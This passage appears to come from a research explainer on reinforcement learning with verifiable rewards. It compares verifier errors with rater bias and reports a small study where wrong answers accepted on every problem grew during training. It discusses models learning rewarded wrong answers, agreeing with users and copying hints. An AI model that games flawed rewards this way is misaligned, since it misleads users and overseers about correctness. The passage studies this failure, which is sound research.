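Some verifiers reject correct answers written in an unexpected form, so they can reward a wrong answer while rejecting a right one. A verifier that accepts every correct answer can at worst give a wrong answer the same reward, whereas a preference reward model can score the wrong answer higher. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 20% of the time, a wrong answer that the verifier accepts 5% of the time, and rejected answers the rest of the time. Ideal RLVR under strong pressure removes the rejected answers and keeps the odds between the other two at four to one, so they end up at 80% and 20%. If a reward model instead scores the wrong answer 0.85 higher than the correct one, as in the earlier example of raters who choose agreement seven times out of ten, then with β = 0.5 the odds shift from four to one in favour of the correct answer to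 about 1.4 to one against it.

Real training departs from this ideal, as the digit task shows. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) studied what determines whether accepted errors grow or shrink. They trained a very small network on 64 multiplication problems, with a verifier that accepted the correct answer and one particular wrong answer for each problem. They kept the number of errors constant but varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer.

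Before training, about 13% of the accepted answers were wrong. When each wrong answer was accepted on only one problem, that share fell to 2.5% after training. When the same wrong answer was accepted on all 64 problems, the share after training averaged 16%, ranging from 2% to 56% over ten runs. At three times the learning rate, the error accepted on every problem grew by 60 percentage points, while the errors accepted on only one problem still shrank. At the highest learning rates, both kinds of error grew.

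This happens because the same network is trained on all the problems. When the verifier rejects an answer on one problem, that answer becomes less likely on the others too, and accepting it makes it more likely. When Li and colleagues gave every problem its own copy of the network, the number of problems that shared an error no longer mattered.

A verifier's errors most resemble rater bias when they occur on almost every problem. A rater's preference for agreement could affect the reward whenever a user states an opinion, so there may be few prompts that discourage the model from agreeing. A mistake in the tests for one programming problem affects the reward only on that problem, and training on other problems may suppress the behavior it rewards.

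For the same reason, the number of errors a verifier makes is a poor guide to the harm they do. Li and colleagues compared two repairs that removed the same number of errors. One removed a wrong answer that the verifier accepted on every problem, and the other removed wrong answers specific to single problems. The first repair left the model 8 percentage points more accurate at one learning rate and 38 points more accurate at a higher one. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) similarly found that the pattern of errors, rather than the error rate, determined whether training slowed down, stalled or collapsed.

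These are small, artificial settings, and Li and colleagues haven't tested their explanation on a full-size language model. The explanation could account for why some earlier studies found that a verifier's errors did little harm, while others found that training amplified them.

Verifier errors also need not resemble human biases, because they depend on what the developer forgot to check, whereas raters can pass on only tendencies that people have. Copying a hint in the digit task looks like human deference only because the researchers put a hint in the prompt and wrote a verifier that accepted it.
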